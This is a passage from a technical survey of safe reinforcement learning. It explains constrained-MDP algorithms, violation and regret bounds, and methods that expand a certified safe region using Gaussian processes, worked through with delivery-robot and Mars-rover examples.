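Without a known safe policy, the robot has nothing to mix new policies with, and its first delivery may exceed the limit. OptPess-PrimalDual, the second algorithm of Liu, Zhou and colleagues, controls violations by putting a weight on cost. In each episode, the agent runs the policy with the highest estimated reward minus the weight times the estimated cost. The weight rises when the estimated cost exceeds the limit, making later policies more cautious, and falls when it is below the limit, though never below zero.

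This agent is optimistic about cost as well as reward. Its pessimism comes from lowering the cost limit in episode $k$ by an amount $\epsilon_k$ that shrinks roughly like $1/\sqrt{k}$. Without this adjustment, estimation errors and the delay in raising the penalty on cost could produce a total violation of order $\sqrt{K}$. The adjustments also add up to order $\sqrt{K}$, and Liu, Zhou and colleagues make them large enough to cancel the part of the violation that grows with $K$. The total violation is then at most a constant, which comes mostly from the early episodes in which the lowered limit may be impossible to meet.

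The constant can be very large. For the delivery robot with a slack of 4 euros, the formula gives about 450 million euros, ignoring constant factors and logarithms. A delivery can exceed the limit by at most 4 euros, so any behavior satisfies this bound for the first 112 million deliveries.

It is also a bound on the net total,

$$\left(\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(V_c^{\pi_k}-\tau\right)\right)_+,$$

where $(x)_+$ means $x$ if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The positive part is outside the sum, so later slack can cancel earlier excess, as it did for the robot that alternated between the edge route and the wall route. A bound on this quantity doesn't guarantee that violations ever stop.

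Li and colleagues give a stronger guarantee. Their agent first looks for a strictly safe policy, concentrating on whichever constraints it is breaking most. It adds up the observed slack during the search, counting episodes above the limit as negative. Once this total is larger than estimation errors could explain, the agent stops searching and builds a safe policy by choosing at random, before each episode, one of the policies it has already run. Some of these may exceed the limit, but their average cost is below it by a known amount. From then on the agent uses this mixture as its known safe policy and, with high probability, never violates the constraint again.

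If $\rho$ is the largest achievable slack, the search takes on the order of $H^4|S|^2|A|/\rho^2$ episodes when there is one constraint, again ignoring logarithms. For the robot with $\rho = 4$, this is about 3 million deliveries, each at most 4 euros over the limit. The bound doesn't let slack in one episode cancel excess in another. The agent doesn't need to know $c_0$ or $\rho$, and its stopping rule detects when the search is over. The barrier method needed a lower limit on transition probabilities to detect when it had finished.

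### Zero violation only in the final policy

Some theorems promise zero violation only for the policy that the agent returns after training. Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, distinguish two goals. Under relaxed feasibility, the returned policy may fall short of the best reward by $\varepsilon$ and exceed the cost limit by $\varepsilon$. Under strict feasibility, it may fall short in reward by $\varepsilon$ but must satisfy the limit exactly. Up to logarithms, their algorithm needs this many episodes:

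$$\text{relaxed: } \frac{|S||A|H^3}{\varepsilon^2}, \qquad \text{strict: } \frac{|S||A|H^5}{\varepsilon^2\rho^2}.$$

No algorithm can do substantially better in either case. The relaxed figure matches the known minimum for learning without any constraint, so adding a constraint barely increases it if small violations are acceptable. The strict figure is larger by a factor of $H^2/\rho^2$. For the delivery robot, this factor is about 12 if the largest achievable slack is 4 euros, 196 if it is 1 euro, and 19,600 if it is 0.1 euros.

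The agent needs the extra episodes because it aims slightly below the limit to leave room for its errors. It lowers the limit by $\rho\varepsilon/(2H)$, which is about 14 cents for a slack of 4 euros and $\varepsilon = 1$. A smaller slack leaves less room to lower the limit, so the agent needs more accurate estimates. It must also know $\rho$ in advance. The analysis assumes that the agent knows the rewards and costs and must learn only the dynamics, but Liu, Li and Yang state that the results extend to unknown rewards and costs.

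The returned policy is a random choice among all the policies the agent ran during training. It satisfies the limit because their average cost does, so some of them may individually be unsafe. A robot that draws a new policy before every delivery stays within the limit on average, but an owner who draws one at random and installs it permanently has no guarantee that it meets the limit.

### Limits on every step

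Under a limit on expected total cost, a robot may drive too fast down one corridor if it drives slowly down the next. Xiong rules this out by giving each state $s$ a cost $c(s)$ between 0 and 1 and adding up every excess separately. If $s_h^k$ is the state at step $h$ of episode $k$, the total violation is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\left(c(s_h^k)-\tau\right)_+.$$

A safe step or episode doesn't reduce this total. The agent doesn't know which states are unsafe and isn't given a safe policy. The only safety assumption is that some policy never reaches an unsafe state from the starting state.

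Xiong's algorithm, SUCBVI, treats a state as safe until its measured cost is clearly above the limit. It records which states have followed each action. Working backward from the end of the episode, it marks a state as dangerous if every action there has led to a dangerous state. It then plans only with actions that have never led to one. These marks resemble those of the barrier method but depend on how many steps remain.

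Its total violation grows no faster than about $\sqrt{|S|T}$ over $T = HK$ steps, plus a constant. The constant accounts for times when an action leads to a state that has never followed it before. This can happen at most $|S|^2|A|H$ times, and each occurrence can cause violations in at most the $H$ steps of one episode.

Xiong also proves a matching lower bound. If an algorithm's expected regret is at most $HK/24$ (about 4% of the largest possible total reward) in every environment, then its expected violation is at least of order $\sqrt{|S|T}$ in some environment. Any algorithm with sublinear regret eventually meets this condition, so the bound applies to it.

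A rough calculation shows where this rate comes from. If a state's cost exceeds the limit by $\Delta$, the agent needs about $1/\Delta^2$ noisy measurements to detect it, and the violations during those visits add up to about $1/\Delta$. For $|S|$ such states, this becomes $|S|/\Delta^2$ visits and a total violation of $|S|/\Delta$. If $\Delta = \sqrt{|S|/T}$, the visits take up all $T$ steps and the total violation is $\sqrt{|S|T}$. For a million deliveries of 14 steps on a floor with 18 squares, $\Delta$ is about 0.001 and the total is about 16,000. The hardest environments are therefore those where the costs of unsafe states exceed the limit only slightly.

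A second theorem shows that safety can also make it harder to earn reward. Xiong constructs a family of environments in which an agent without constraints could keep its regret well below $\sqrt{T}$. But any agent whose violations grow no faster than $T^{1-\delta}$, for some fixed $\delta > 0$, has regret of at least order $\sqrt{H|S|T}$ in at least one of these environments.

### Why the lower bound doesn't contradict bounded violation

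Liu, Zhou and colleagues prove that an agent without a known safe policy can keep its total violation below a constant, while Xiong proves that the total must grow like $\sqrt{|S|T}$. The results are compatible because they define total violation differently. Liu, Zhou and colleagues let an episode below the limit cancel an earlier episode above it, whereas Xiong counts every excess permanently. The zero-violation theorem is compatible with Xiong's lower bound too, because it assumes the agent knows a safe policy, which Xiong's agent does not. It also limits only the average cost of an episode, so it allows visits to states that would be unsafe under Xiong's definition.

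Cancellation between episodes can't be the whole explanation, though, because the bound of Li and colleagues is also constant and counts only positive excesses. But their bound grows without limit as the slack approaches zero. It also limits the expected cost of an episode or of a particular step, averaged over the states the agent might be in, whereas Xiong counts the state the agent actually reaches.

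For each $T$, Xiong's lower bound has to hold in only one environment, which may change with $T$. If every unsafe state in an environment exceeds the limit by at least a fixed margin $\Delta$, SUCBVI also has a constant bound, of order $|S|/\Delta + |S|^2|A|H^2$ up to logarithms. For large $T$, environments where its violations are of order $\sqrt{|S|T}$ must therefore have margins that shrink at least about as fast as $\sqrt{|S|/T}$. So no single constant bound works for all environments.

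### Avoiding every unsafe step

An agent can meet a limit on every step if it starts with enough knowledge. In *A Near-Optimal Algorithm for Safe Reinforcement Learning Under Instantaneous Hard Constraints*, Shi, Liang and Shroff (2023) study an agent that must never make a transition whose cost exceeds the limit. The agent knows the rewards but not the costs or the transition probabilities. They make two assumptions about what it knows and argue that both are necessary.

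The agent must know which states can follow each action, though not how likely they are. Suppose it doesn't know whether a fast turn can end on the stairs. It may fall if it takes the turn, but if it avoids the turn, it may needlessly give up the best policy and lose reward in every episode.

The agent also needs a known safe subgraph, meaning all the states that some safe policy can reach and the actions it takes there. Without one, the agent could not avoid unsafe actions in the first episode. A strictly safe policy, as Liu, Zhou and colleagues define it, would not be enough, because it may still make some transitions above the limit.

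The algorithm first collects data inside the safe subgraph. It then works backward from the last step, allowing an action only if it estimates every possible next state to be safe. Shi and colleagues assume that transition probabilities and costs are linear functions of known features of each transition, so measurements of familiar transitions also provide information about unfamiliar ones. The algorithm adds bonuses for uncertain transitions and for uncertain parts of the graph before and after them, because caution at one step may keep the agent from reaching the best actions at another.

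Regret is at most of order $n^{3/2}H^3\sqrt{K}/\Delta_c$, where $n$ is the number of features and $\Delta_c$ is a parameter related to safety. Shi and colleagues prove a lower bound of order $\max(nH\sqrt{K},\, H/\Delta_c^2)$, so a small $\Delta_c$ slows learning for every safe algorithm, as with slack.

On the slippery floor, this requirement keeps the robot at the west end of the building, as the barrier method does. The robot's regret may still be low, because the best safe policy doesn't deliver any parcels either.

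### Costs that change between episodes

The costs so far have come from a fixed distribution, which keeps the robot's old measurements useful. *Rate-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Linear CMDPs* (Yu, Wei and Lee, 2026) allows both the rewards and the costs to change arbitrarily from one episode to the next. The dynamics are fixed but unknown. The model is also linear in known features, and neither the bounds nor the computing time depends on the number of states.

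Over $K$ episodes, regret and total violation both provably grow no faster than about $\sqrt{K}$, even if slack in one episode can't cancel excess in another. The best earlier method for a similar problem had bounds of order $K^{3/4}$. Reducing the bound on the average violation per episode tenfold now takes 100 times as many episodes, instead of 10,000 times as many.

This algorithm also puts a penalty weight on cost, but it raises the weight only in response to positive estimated violations. A correction that depends on past weights keeps the weight from growing too large. Other methods rely on slack for this, so their bounds get worse as slack shrinks. Yu and colleagues don't require a strictly safe policy to exist, and their bounds don't depend on slack.

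They do assume that some policy satisfies the limit in every episode, and they measure regret against the best such policy. If the reference policy had to satisfy the limit only on average over all episodes, no algorithm could keep both regret and violation sublinear.

After each episode, the agent also learns the rewards and costs of every action in every state, including those it didn't try, which is much more information than the delivery robot gets. The method can be adapted to an agent that observes costs only along its own path if the costs come from a fixed distribution. But if they change arbitrarily, the robot would have to find out after each delivery how much damage it would have done on every route it didn't take.

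## Expanding a known safe region

A robot that learns from a damage signal has to have accidents. It may be able to avoid them altogether if it can measure something that changes gradually as danger gets closer, such as the steepness of the ground. It also needs a few states it already knows are safe. It can take measurements from these states, work out how close the nearest danger could be, and extend its safe region a little at a time.

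*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) proves that expanding a known safe region works under certain assumptions and tests the approach on a simulated Mars rover.

### From one safe square to the next

Each state $s$ has a safety value $g(s)$, and the state is safe if $g(s)$ is at least a threshold $h$. The agent knows $h$ but not $g$, and it gets a noisy measurement of $g$ at each state it visits. For now, each action has a deterministic outcome that the agent knows in advance.

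Measurements tell the agent nothing about unvisited states unless nearby states have similar values. The Lipschitz assumption is that the value cannot change faster than a known rate $L$:

$$|g(s) - g(s')| \le L\, d(s,s'),$$

where $d(s,s')$ is the distance between the two states. Suppose the agent's measurements show that the value at a safe state $s'$ is at least $l(s')$. The agent can then certify any state $s$ for which

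$$l(s') - L\, d(s,s') \ge h.$$

With a lower bound of 0.8, a rate of 0.5 per metre and a threshold of 0, this rule certifies everything within $0.8/0.5 = 1.6$ metres. On a floor of one-metre squares, that covers the eight surrounding squares, whose centres are 1 or 1.41 metres away. It doesn't cover a square 2 metres away, where the value could be as low as −0.2.

The robot has to take new measurements to certify more squares. Its lower bound on the value at an adjacent square is only 0.3, which is too low to certify anything new. If it drives there and its measurements raise the bound to 0.7, it can certify everything within 1.4 metres of that square, including the next square along.

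The method depends on a suitable safety value. Tilt would not protect the delivery robot from the stairs, because the floor is level right up to the edge. The distance to the nearest drop would work better. It can't shrink by more than one metre for each metre the robot travels, so its rate is guaranteed to be at most 1.

### Why every visited state is safe

The lower bounds have to allow for noise. Turchetta and colleagues use a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the value at every state from the measurements so far and gives each prediction a margin of error. The margin is small near measured states and large far from them. They make the margins wide enough that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the true value is within the margin of the prediction at all states and all times.

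Suppose this is the case. The proof that the agent stays safe is by induction on the certified region:

1. The initial region is safe by assumption.
2. Suppose that the region is safe after $t-1$ rounds of measurement, so the agent can safely take the next one. If the rule then adds a state $s$ because of its distance from a state $s'$ in the region,

$$g(s) \ge g(s') - L\,d(s,s') \ge l(s') - L\,d(s,s') \ge h.$$

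The first inequality is the Lipschitz assumption, the second holds because the interval at $s'$ contains the true value, and the third is the expansion rule. The new state is therefore safe, and so is the enlarged region. Since the agent enters only certified states, every state it visits is safe with probability at least $1-\delta$.

As in the method of Lew and colleagues, the chance of failure doesn't grow with the length of the run. The argument also holds when states aren't physical locations, so the same rule can expand a safe set of controller settings or whole policies.

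### Getting back out

A certified state can still trap the agent. In Moldovan and Abbeel's simulation, a rover could drive into a crater without exceeding its slope limit.

Turchetta and colleagues add a state to the safe region only if the agent can reach it from that region in one step and can get back through certified states. They check whether a state is safe separately from whether the agent can return from it. This takes less computation than Moldovan and Abbeel's method, in which the agent solves a large optimisation problem at every step.

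Their test area was 120 by 70 metres of real Martian terrain, divided into one-metre squares. The simulated rover could climb slopes of up to 30 degrees, and they set its safety limit at 25. It started on a plain between a hill it couldn't climb and a crater it couldn't leave. They ran the full method and four alternatives for 525 rounds, or until the first unsafe action.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
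| Full method | Explored over 80% of the safely reachable area without an unsafe action |
| No check for a way back | Soon got stuck with no safe path to its next target |
| No slope limit | Crossed the edge of the crater and attempted an unsafe action |
| Random exploration | Attempted an unsafe action after some exploration |
| Safe, but measures wherever it is most uncertain | Stayed safe but explored only a small part of the area |

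The last alternative shows why the choice of measurements matters. The full method measures only at states where a good result would certify a new state as safe, and it picks the most uncertain of these.

The theorem doesn't cover this experiment, because Turchetta and colleagues used much narrower margins than it requires. With $\delta$ at 5%, their formula requires margins more than 250 times as wide after 100 measurements. With the margins they used, the true value has about an 8% chance, under the model, of being below any particular lower bound. They also certified states directly from the model's predictions instead of using the Lipschitz rule. The five degrees between the safety limit and the rover's real limit gave the rover some extra protection.

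The agent may also lose its way back if safety values change over time. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes with Time-Variant Safety* (Wachi, Kajino and Munawar, 2018) points out that the safe region can then shrink until the agent has no viable action.

### How long exploration takes

Turchetta and colleagues also prove that exploration finishes. Let $n$ be the number of states that the agent could certify if it measured perfectly. By the time the number of measurements $t$ satisfies

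$$\frac{t}{\beta_t \gamma_t} \ge \frac{C\,n}{\varepsilon^2},$$

the agent has certified every state that it could certify if its measurements were accurate to within $\varepsilon$. Here $\beta_t$ sets the width of the margins, $\gamma_t$ measures how much $t$ measurements can reveal about the safety value, and $C$ depends on the noise. The proof divides the search into stages. After enough measurements without any expansion, the margins at the useful states have shrunk to $\varepsilon$, so any state that the agent can certify at that accuracy joins the region. The region can't grow more than $n$ times.

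This bound is finite, but for 1,000 states, with the noise and accuracy of the Mars experiment and $\delta$ at 5%, it exceeds 500 billion measurements, even if we set $\gamma_t$ to 1, which is too low.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Wachi and Sui, 2020) adds an unknown reward, since an agent such as a Mars rover has to perform a task as well as explore safely. The agent, SNO-MDP, first expands the safe region and then looks for reward inside it, optimistically treating each uncertain reward as high. With high probability it stays safe throughout, and its policy is near-optimal at all but a bounded number of steps. The bound resembles the earlier one but also includes the time needed to travel between states, because the agent has to move to each place where it takes a measurement.

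Mapping the whole safe region can waste time if the best rewards are close by, so Wachi and Sui let the agent stop early. The agent plans as if every uncertified state that might be safe were safe and had the highest plausible reward, and every certified state had the lowest. If this plan still stays inside the certified region, the agent has no reason to expand the region further. On a 40 by 30 grid of Mars terrain, stopping early raised the total reward from 49% to 78% of what an agent with full knowledge would have earned. None of the compared methods took an unsafe action.

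Gaussian processes become slow as data accumulate, because the computing time grows with the cube of the number of measurements. Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026), in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, replace them with a weighted average of the measurements taken within a distance $\lambda$ of each state. The agent keeps running totals for each state, so an update takes the same time however many measurements it already has. If the average gives equal weight to $N$ nearby measurements with noise level $\sigma$, the margin of error is

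$$L\lambda + \frac{\sigma\sqrt{1+N}}{N}\sqrt{2\ln\left(\frac{2|S|\sqrt{1+N}}{\delta}\right)}.$$

The first term allows for differences between the state and its neighbours, and the second for noise. With the settings of the 20 by 20 grid experiment, the margin is about 0.33 after one measurement, 0.14 after ten and 0.10 after a hundred. It never falls below $L\lambda = 0.08$, because more measurements reduce only the noise term.

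Murali and colleagues prove safety with the same induction as above. They also prove that exploration ends after at most $D|S|N$ steps, where $D$ is the longest distance the agent may have to travel between two certified states and $N$ is now the number of measurements needed to reduce the margin to a chosen target. For a target of 0.1 on this grid, $N$ is 97. If the whole grid is safe, $D$ is 38 and the bound is about 1.5 million steps. They note that real searches finish sooner because each measurement also gives information about neighbouring states.

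The final policy's total reward is then within $2 \times 0.1/(1-0.99) = 20$ of the best policy's, where 0.99 is the discount factor. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the largest possible total is 100. The proof establishes this bound only relative to policies that stay inside the certified region, because the agent can't collect rewards from safe states it hasn't certified.

On a 40 by 40 grid of Mars terrain, Murali and colleagues' method explored in 0.79 seconds without a violation. SNO-MDP took 10.73 seconds and had one violation, although its margins were set by hand rather than by its theorem. They also report that their method certified nearly three times as many safe states as SNO-MDP, 1,979 against 674. The 1,979 can't be a count of distinct squares, because the grid has only 1,600, and about a sixth of those are unsafe.

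### When the agent doesn't know where its actions lead

Turchetta and colleagues, Wachi and Sui, and Murali and colleagues all assume known, deterministic dynamics. If the dynamics are unknown, certifying a square as safe isn't enough, because the robot may aim for it and end up somewhere else.

*Efficient and Safe Exploration in Deterministic Markov Decision Processes* (Bıyık, Margoliash et al., 2019) applies the Lipschitz assumption to the dynamics. Suppose a robot on a straight track has learned that the command "forward" takes it from 2 metres to 3 metres, and it knows that the same command, given at two points a distance $d$ apart, leads to points at most $1.2d$ apart. From 2.5 metres, the command must therefore take it somewhere between 2.4 and 3.6 metres. The robot may use the command at 2.5 metres only if that whole range is safe. Each new transition narrows the possible outcomes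 of others, which lets the safe region grow.

In this method, a state is safe if the robot knows how to get from it back to its initial region. The guarantee holds with certainty because each action always has the same result and the robot observes that result exactly. But the method guards only against getting stuck, so it would allow a collision that damages the robot without preventing its return.

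Random dynamics are harder, because the agent must know every possible outcome of an action before it tries that action. Roderick, Nagarajan and Kolter (2020), in *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies*, solve this with two kinds of prior knowledge: the smallest transition probability $p_{\min}$, and a list of analogies between actions in different states. They give the example of a tightrope walker who practises on a rope close to the ground. (Similarity between situations can also help an agent decide when to ask for help.)

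Suppose the floor by the mail room has the same polish as the floor beside the stairs. The delivery robot knows that the probabilities of corresponding movements in the two places differ by at most 0.0025 in total, and that $p_{\min}$ is 0.01. If the robot can slide south beside the stairs, it does so with probability at least 0.01, so it must slide south by the mail room with probability at least 0.0075. The robot can therefore find out everything that might happen beside the stairs by practising by the mail room, where it is safe.

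Roderick and colleagues' agent, ASE, adds an action to its safe set only if it can establish a return path that stays safe whatever happens. With probability at least $1-\delta$, it never takes a dangerous action, and a polynomial bounds the number of steps at which its policy is more than $\varepsilon$ worse than the best safe policy that always keeps a way back to the initial region. In two simulated environments, ASE never reached a dangerous state, while three ordinary learning algorithms reached between 83 and 5,016 on average.

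ASE is given the immediately dangerous actions from the start and has to learn only which other actions lead to them. On the slippery floor, it would keep the robot at the west end, as the barrier method does, but without the robot falling first. The squares next to the desk are also safe to stay in, but the robot cannot reach them without risk.

### Two islands

Even an agent that can go anywhere may be unable to expand its safe region. Suppose a drone chooses a landing place every day. It knows one island is safe, and it can measure the firmness of the ground wherever it lands. Firmness falls to the safety threshold of 0 at the shore and can change by at most 0.5 per kilometre. A second island lies 2 kilometres away across water, where landing is unsafe. The second island's firmness could be anything from −1 to 1, so the drone cannot tell whether it is solid rock or a swamp.

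Even if the drone measured every point of the first island perfectly, it would not know whether the second is solid. If it must be certain of landing safely, it can never try the second island. Suppose that landing on the first island earns a reward of at most 0.3 a day, and that the second is solid and would earn 1. The drone then misses out on at least 0.7 a day, or 700 over 1,000 days.

Sridharan and Yoo (2024), in *Online Learning with Unknown Constraints*, prove this in general for repeated decisions without states. Suppose a set of safe actions contains every action the agent initially knows to be safe, and even perfect measurements of the actions in this set would not show that any action outside it is safe. If the best action in the set is worse than the best safe action by $c$ per round, then any safe algorithm has regret of at least $cT$ over $T$ rounds.

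The theorem applies to algorithms that are safe with high probability, but only under a further condition. If there were a hundred untested actions and only one was harmful, an algorithm could pick one at random with a 1% chance of harm, and might avoid the loss. This isn't possible in the island example, because the whole second island may be a swamp. A drone with a 5% limit on the chance of an unsafe landing can try that island with probability at most 5%, so its expected loss is still at least 95% of 700.

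Sridharan and Yoo also show that the initial set must be informative. Suppose a robot's vibration is proportional to its speed, and the only speed it knows to be safe is zero. It measures no vibration however rough the floor is, so it never learns how fast it may go. If it can start with a range of low speeds, it can measure the ratio of vibration to speed and work out the limit. For linear constraints and losses, they give an algorithm with regret of order $\sqrt{T}/b$, ignoring logarithms and the number of dimensions, where $b$ is the size of the initial safe range.

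A safe region can sometimes expand across a gap between islands. One of Roderick and colleagues' test environments has five islands surrounded by dangerous squares, and their agent can jump from one to another. It can use analogies to learn about a jump before making it, whereas the drone has no evidence that connects the ground on its two islands.

### When the assumed rate is wrong

The safety proof fails if the value can change faster than the assumed rate. Suppose an engineer assumes 0.5 per metre but the true rate is 1. A lower bound of 0.8 certifies everything within 1.6 metres, although the value could reach the threshold after only 0.8 metres. All eight surrounding squares could then be unsafe, and the robot would be allowed to enter any of them. The failure probability $\delta$ accounts only for measurement noise, not for this mistake.

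In Murali and colleagues' method, the assumed rate also affects the margins of error. With their settings, including a rate of 0.08, ten nearby measurements give a margin of 0.14. If the true rate were 0.3, the margin would have to be 0.36, so even the lower bounds at measured states could be wrong. They also assumed 0.08 for the Mars terrain. At that rate, the ground needs at least seven squares to change from level to their limit of 29 degrees, but at a sharp crater rim the slope could change that much over far fewer squares.

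As Bıyık and colleagues note, a rate that is too high keeps the guarantee valid but makes exploration less efficient. It can also stop exploration completely. At a rate of 1, a lower bound of 0.8 certifies only states within 0.8 metres, so a robot on one-metre squares can't move to any of its neighbours. If more measurements don't raise the bound to at least 1, the robot stays stuck and, like the drone, loses reward on every round. Smaller squares would help, but the robot would have more states to measure.

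Measurements can sometimes show that the assumed rate is too low. If two squares one metre apart have values of 0.8 and 0.1, and noise can't explain the difference, the rate must be at least 0.7 per metre. But measurements inside the safe region can't confirm that the rate holds outside it, where the ground may fall away more steeply. The engineer has to know the rate from another source, as with the smallest transition probability. For example, geometry limits how fast the distance to a drop can change.

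## Robots and other systems with continuous unknown dynamics

Expanding a safe region square by square suits a grid, but a moving robot also has a speed, a heading and other quantities that vary continuously. A remote-controlled race car that researchers at ETH Zurich use to test safe learning has seven state variables and two control inputs. Dividing each of these nine quantities into only ten intervals would produce a billion state-action pairs to learn about. Methods for such systems instead learn a function that predicts the next state, and they assume the function is smooth, so each measurement also provides information about nearby states and actions.

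### Calibrated models

Suppose the delivery robot drives at varying speeds and has to stop before the top of the stairs. The weight of its parcel is unknown, so how well it brakes is also unknown. It predicts from earlier stops that it will need 1 metre to stop, give or take 0.4 metres. If the true distance is certain to lie in this range, the robot stays safe by braking at least 1.4 metres before the edge. More stops might narrow the range to 0.1 metres either way, and the robot could then start braking 1.1 metres from the edge.

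A calibrated model provides a range like this for every state and action. The next state is $s' = f(s,a) + w$, where $f$ is the unknown dynamics and $w$ is random noise. After $n$ episodes, the model predicts the value $\mu_{n,j}(s,a)$ for component $j$ of the next state, with an uncertainty $\sigma_{n,j}(s,a)$. The model is calibrated if, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$|\mu_{n,j}(s,a) - f_j(s,a)| \le \beta_n\, \sigma_{n,j}(s,a)$$

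for all states, actions, components and episodes at once. The number $\beta_n$ sets the width of the error band. Any function that stays inside the band is a plausible model of the robot, and a policy that is safe under every plausible model is safe in reality if the band contains the truth.

Most of the theory builds this band with a Gaussian process, which treats the unknown function as a random draw from a large family of functions. A kernel $k$ specifies how closely the function's values at two inputs are related, and it usually falls towards zero as the inputs move apart. Suppose each value has variance 1 before the robot has any data, and the robot takes one measurement with noise variance 0.01. The variance at another input then falls to $1 - k^2/1.01$, where $k$ is the kernel value between that input and the measured one. The standard deviation there is 0.44 if $k = 0.9$ and 0.87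 if $k = 0.5$.

Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give the width of the band as

$$\beta_n = B + \sqrt{2\left(\gamma + 1 + \ln\frac{d_s}{\delta}\right)}.$$

Here $d_s$ is the number of state components, and $\gamma$ is the information gain, the most that the measurements so far could have reduced the uncertainty. $B$ is an upper bound on the function's norm in a space defined by the kernel, which limits how large and irregular the function can be. With $B = 1$, $\gamma = 10$, four components and $\delta = 0.05$, the band extends about 6.5 standard deviations to each side of the prediction, compared with about two for an ordinary 95% interval for a single value.

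The engineer has to supply $B$, and the guarantee fails if $B$ is too low. As with the assumed rate of change on Mars, data from familiar states cannot prove that the function is just as smooth elsewhere.

Most of these theorems also assume that the noise is Gaussian with the same known variance everywhere. The slippery floor violates this assumption, because the robot moves as intended 99 times in 100 and otherwise slides a whole square. The assumption serves the same purpose as the smallest transition probability in finite models, because it rules out rare, large deviations that a finite number of samples could miss.

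### Exploring with safe policies only

As, Sukhija and colleagues (2024), in *ACTSAFE*, combined a calibrated model with a set of safe policies that grows during learning. Their algorithm, ActSafe, learns in episodes of $T$ steps with a reset after each one, and the requirement is a limit $d$ on the expected total cost of an episode. They assume that:

- the agent starts with at least one policy that meets the limit;
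- the dynamics and the cost are Lipschitz, so neither can change faster than a fixed rate, and every policy is continuous;
- the noise is Gaussian and independent from step to step;
- the dynamics have a norm of at most $B$ under a known kernel;
- the agent knows the cost and reward functions, both of which are bounded.

The last assumption means that the agent is given the definition of "unsafe" from the start. If the agent could measure an unknown cost, it could add that cost to the quantities its model predicts, but the cost would have to be smooth too. As and colleagues give the example of a cost of 1 for each collision, which isn't Lipschitz because it jumps from 0 to 1 at contact.

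ActSafe computes a pessimistic cost $P_n(\pi)$ for each policy, which is its highest expected cost under any plausible model. It adds a new policy $\pi$ to the safe set if the set already contains a policy $\pi'$ for which

$$P_n(\pi') + D(\pi, \pi') \le d.$$

$D$ limits how much the costs of two policies can differ. This applies the expansion rule for states to whole policies, and the same induction proves safety.

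If two policies never differ by more than $a$ in the action they choose, $D$ is at most

$$a\,T\left(L_c + \frac{T\, C_{\max} L_f}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $L_c$ and $L_f$ are the Lipschitz rates of the cost and the dynamics, $C_{\max}$ is the highest cost of a step and $\sigma$ is the noise level. Suppose a delivery takes 14 steps, each step costs at most 1 euro, both rates are 1 and $\sigma$ is 0.1. The limit is 10 euros and the known policy costs at most 7 euros under every plausible model. The robot may then change its actions by at most 0.0015. If the action is a speed in metres per second, it needs more than 650 expansions to drive 1 metre per second faster, even if the pessimistic cost never rises.

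ActSafe begins with an exploration phase that ignores reward. In each episode of this phase, it runs the safe policy that could pass through the most uncertain states under some plausible model. The best policy may lie outside the initial safe set, and an agent that only pursued reward might never collect the data needed to certify it. After exploration, ActSafe maximises reward within the set it has certified.

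With probability at least $1-\delta$, every policy that ActSafe runs meets the limit. After $n^*$ episodes, it can also compute a policy whose reward is within $\varepsilon$ of the best that the agent could certify in $m$ expansions if it knew the costs to within $\varepsilon$. The number of episodes must satisfy

$$\frac{n^*}{\gamma\,\beta^4} \ge \frac{(m+1)\,T^6\,C^4\, d_s\,\sigma_0^2}{\varepsilon^2 \log(1+\sigma_0^2/\sigma^2)}.$$

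Here $\sigma_0$ is the model's uncertainty before any data, and $C$ is $(1+\sqrt{d_s})/\sigma$ times the largest of $\sigma_0$, the maximum cost and the maximum reward. (The published theorem leaves out the division by $\sigma$, but its proof includes it.)

The bound is finite but very large. For the 14-step delivery, with four state components, rewards of at most 1 per step, $\sigma_0 = 1$, $\varepsilon = 1$ and enough expansions to gain 1 metre per second, it exceeds $3 \times 10^{15}$ deliveries. This figure sets $\beta$ and $\gamma$ to 1, which is too low, so the actual bound is even larger. Doubling the length of the episode multiplies the bound by 64. Halving the noise raises the bound more than tenfold, although less noise should make learning easier. This happens because the proof relies on noise to blur small differences between models, so with less noise the same error in the dynamics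 can change the predicted cost by more.

ActSafe needed far less data in simulation. As and colleagues tested it with Gaussian processes on two standard tasks: swinging up a pendulum without exceeding a speed limit, and swinging up a pole on a cart that must stay near the middle of its track. After ten episodes of exploration, ActSafe had not broken the limit in either task. A version that planned with the average prediction and ignored the error band was unsafe, as was OPAX, an exploration method without safety constraints. However, ActSafe ended with a lower reward than both.

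### Three later methods

ActSafe requires resets, may collect very little reward while it explores, and has to search for the worst case among infinitely many models. Three later methods each address at least one of these problems. Vignola and colleagues introduce SBSRL, an abbreviation of their paper's title. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) introduces SOOPER, which can hand control to a cautious policy during an episode. Prajapat and colleagues introduce SageDynX, which needs no resets.

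| Method | What the agent starts with | Guarantee, with high probability | Robots in the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| SBSRL | A rough model with a known error limit, and a policy that is strictly safe under every model within that limit | Expected cost within the limit in every episode, and a near-optimal policy in finite time | Simulated robots and a real race car |
| SOOPER | A cautious policy that is safe under every initially plausible model | Expected cost within the limit in every episode, and a bound on total regret | Simulated robots and a real race car |
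| SageDynX | A region where it can stay for ever, and a limit on the noise | No forbidden state at any step, and a near-optimal policy in finite time without resets | Simulated drone and car |

All three rely on the same kind of smoothness assumption as ActSafe. SageDynX gives the strictest safety guarantee, since a limit on expected cost allows some episodes to exceed it.

### Checking a finite number of models

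SBSRL avoids searching for the worst case by drawing $M$ complete models at random from the Gaussian process before learning starts. It runs only policies that meet a slightly lowered cost limit under all $M$ models. If at least one sampled model is within $\zeta$ of the true dynamics everywhere, and the limit is low enough to cover the remaining difference, the policy is safe on the real system. As data arrive, the agent clips each sample to the current error band. If the band is valid, clipping a sample never moves it further from the true dynamics.

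The agent has to lower the limit by

$$\zeta\,\frac{\sqrt{d_s}\, T^2 C_{\max}}{\sigma}.$$

This must be less than the slack of the known safe policy, or there may be no policy that qualifies. For the 14-step delivery with a slack of 3 euros, $\zeta$ must be below about 0.0008. If position is measured in metres, at least one sampled model must predict the robot's next position to within a millimetre in every state.

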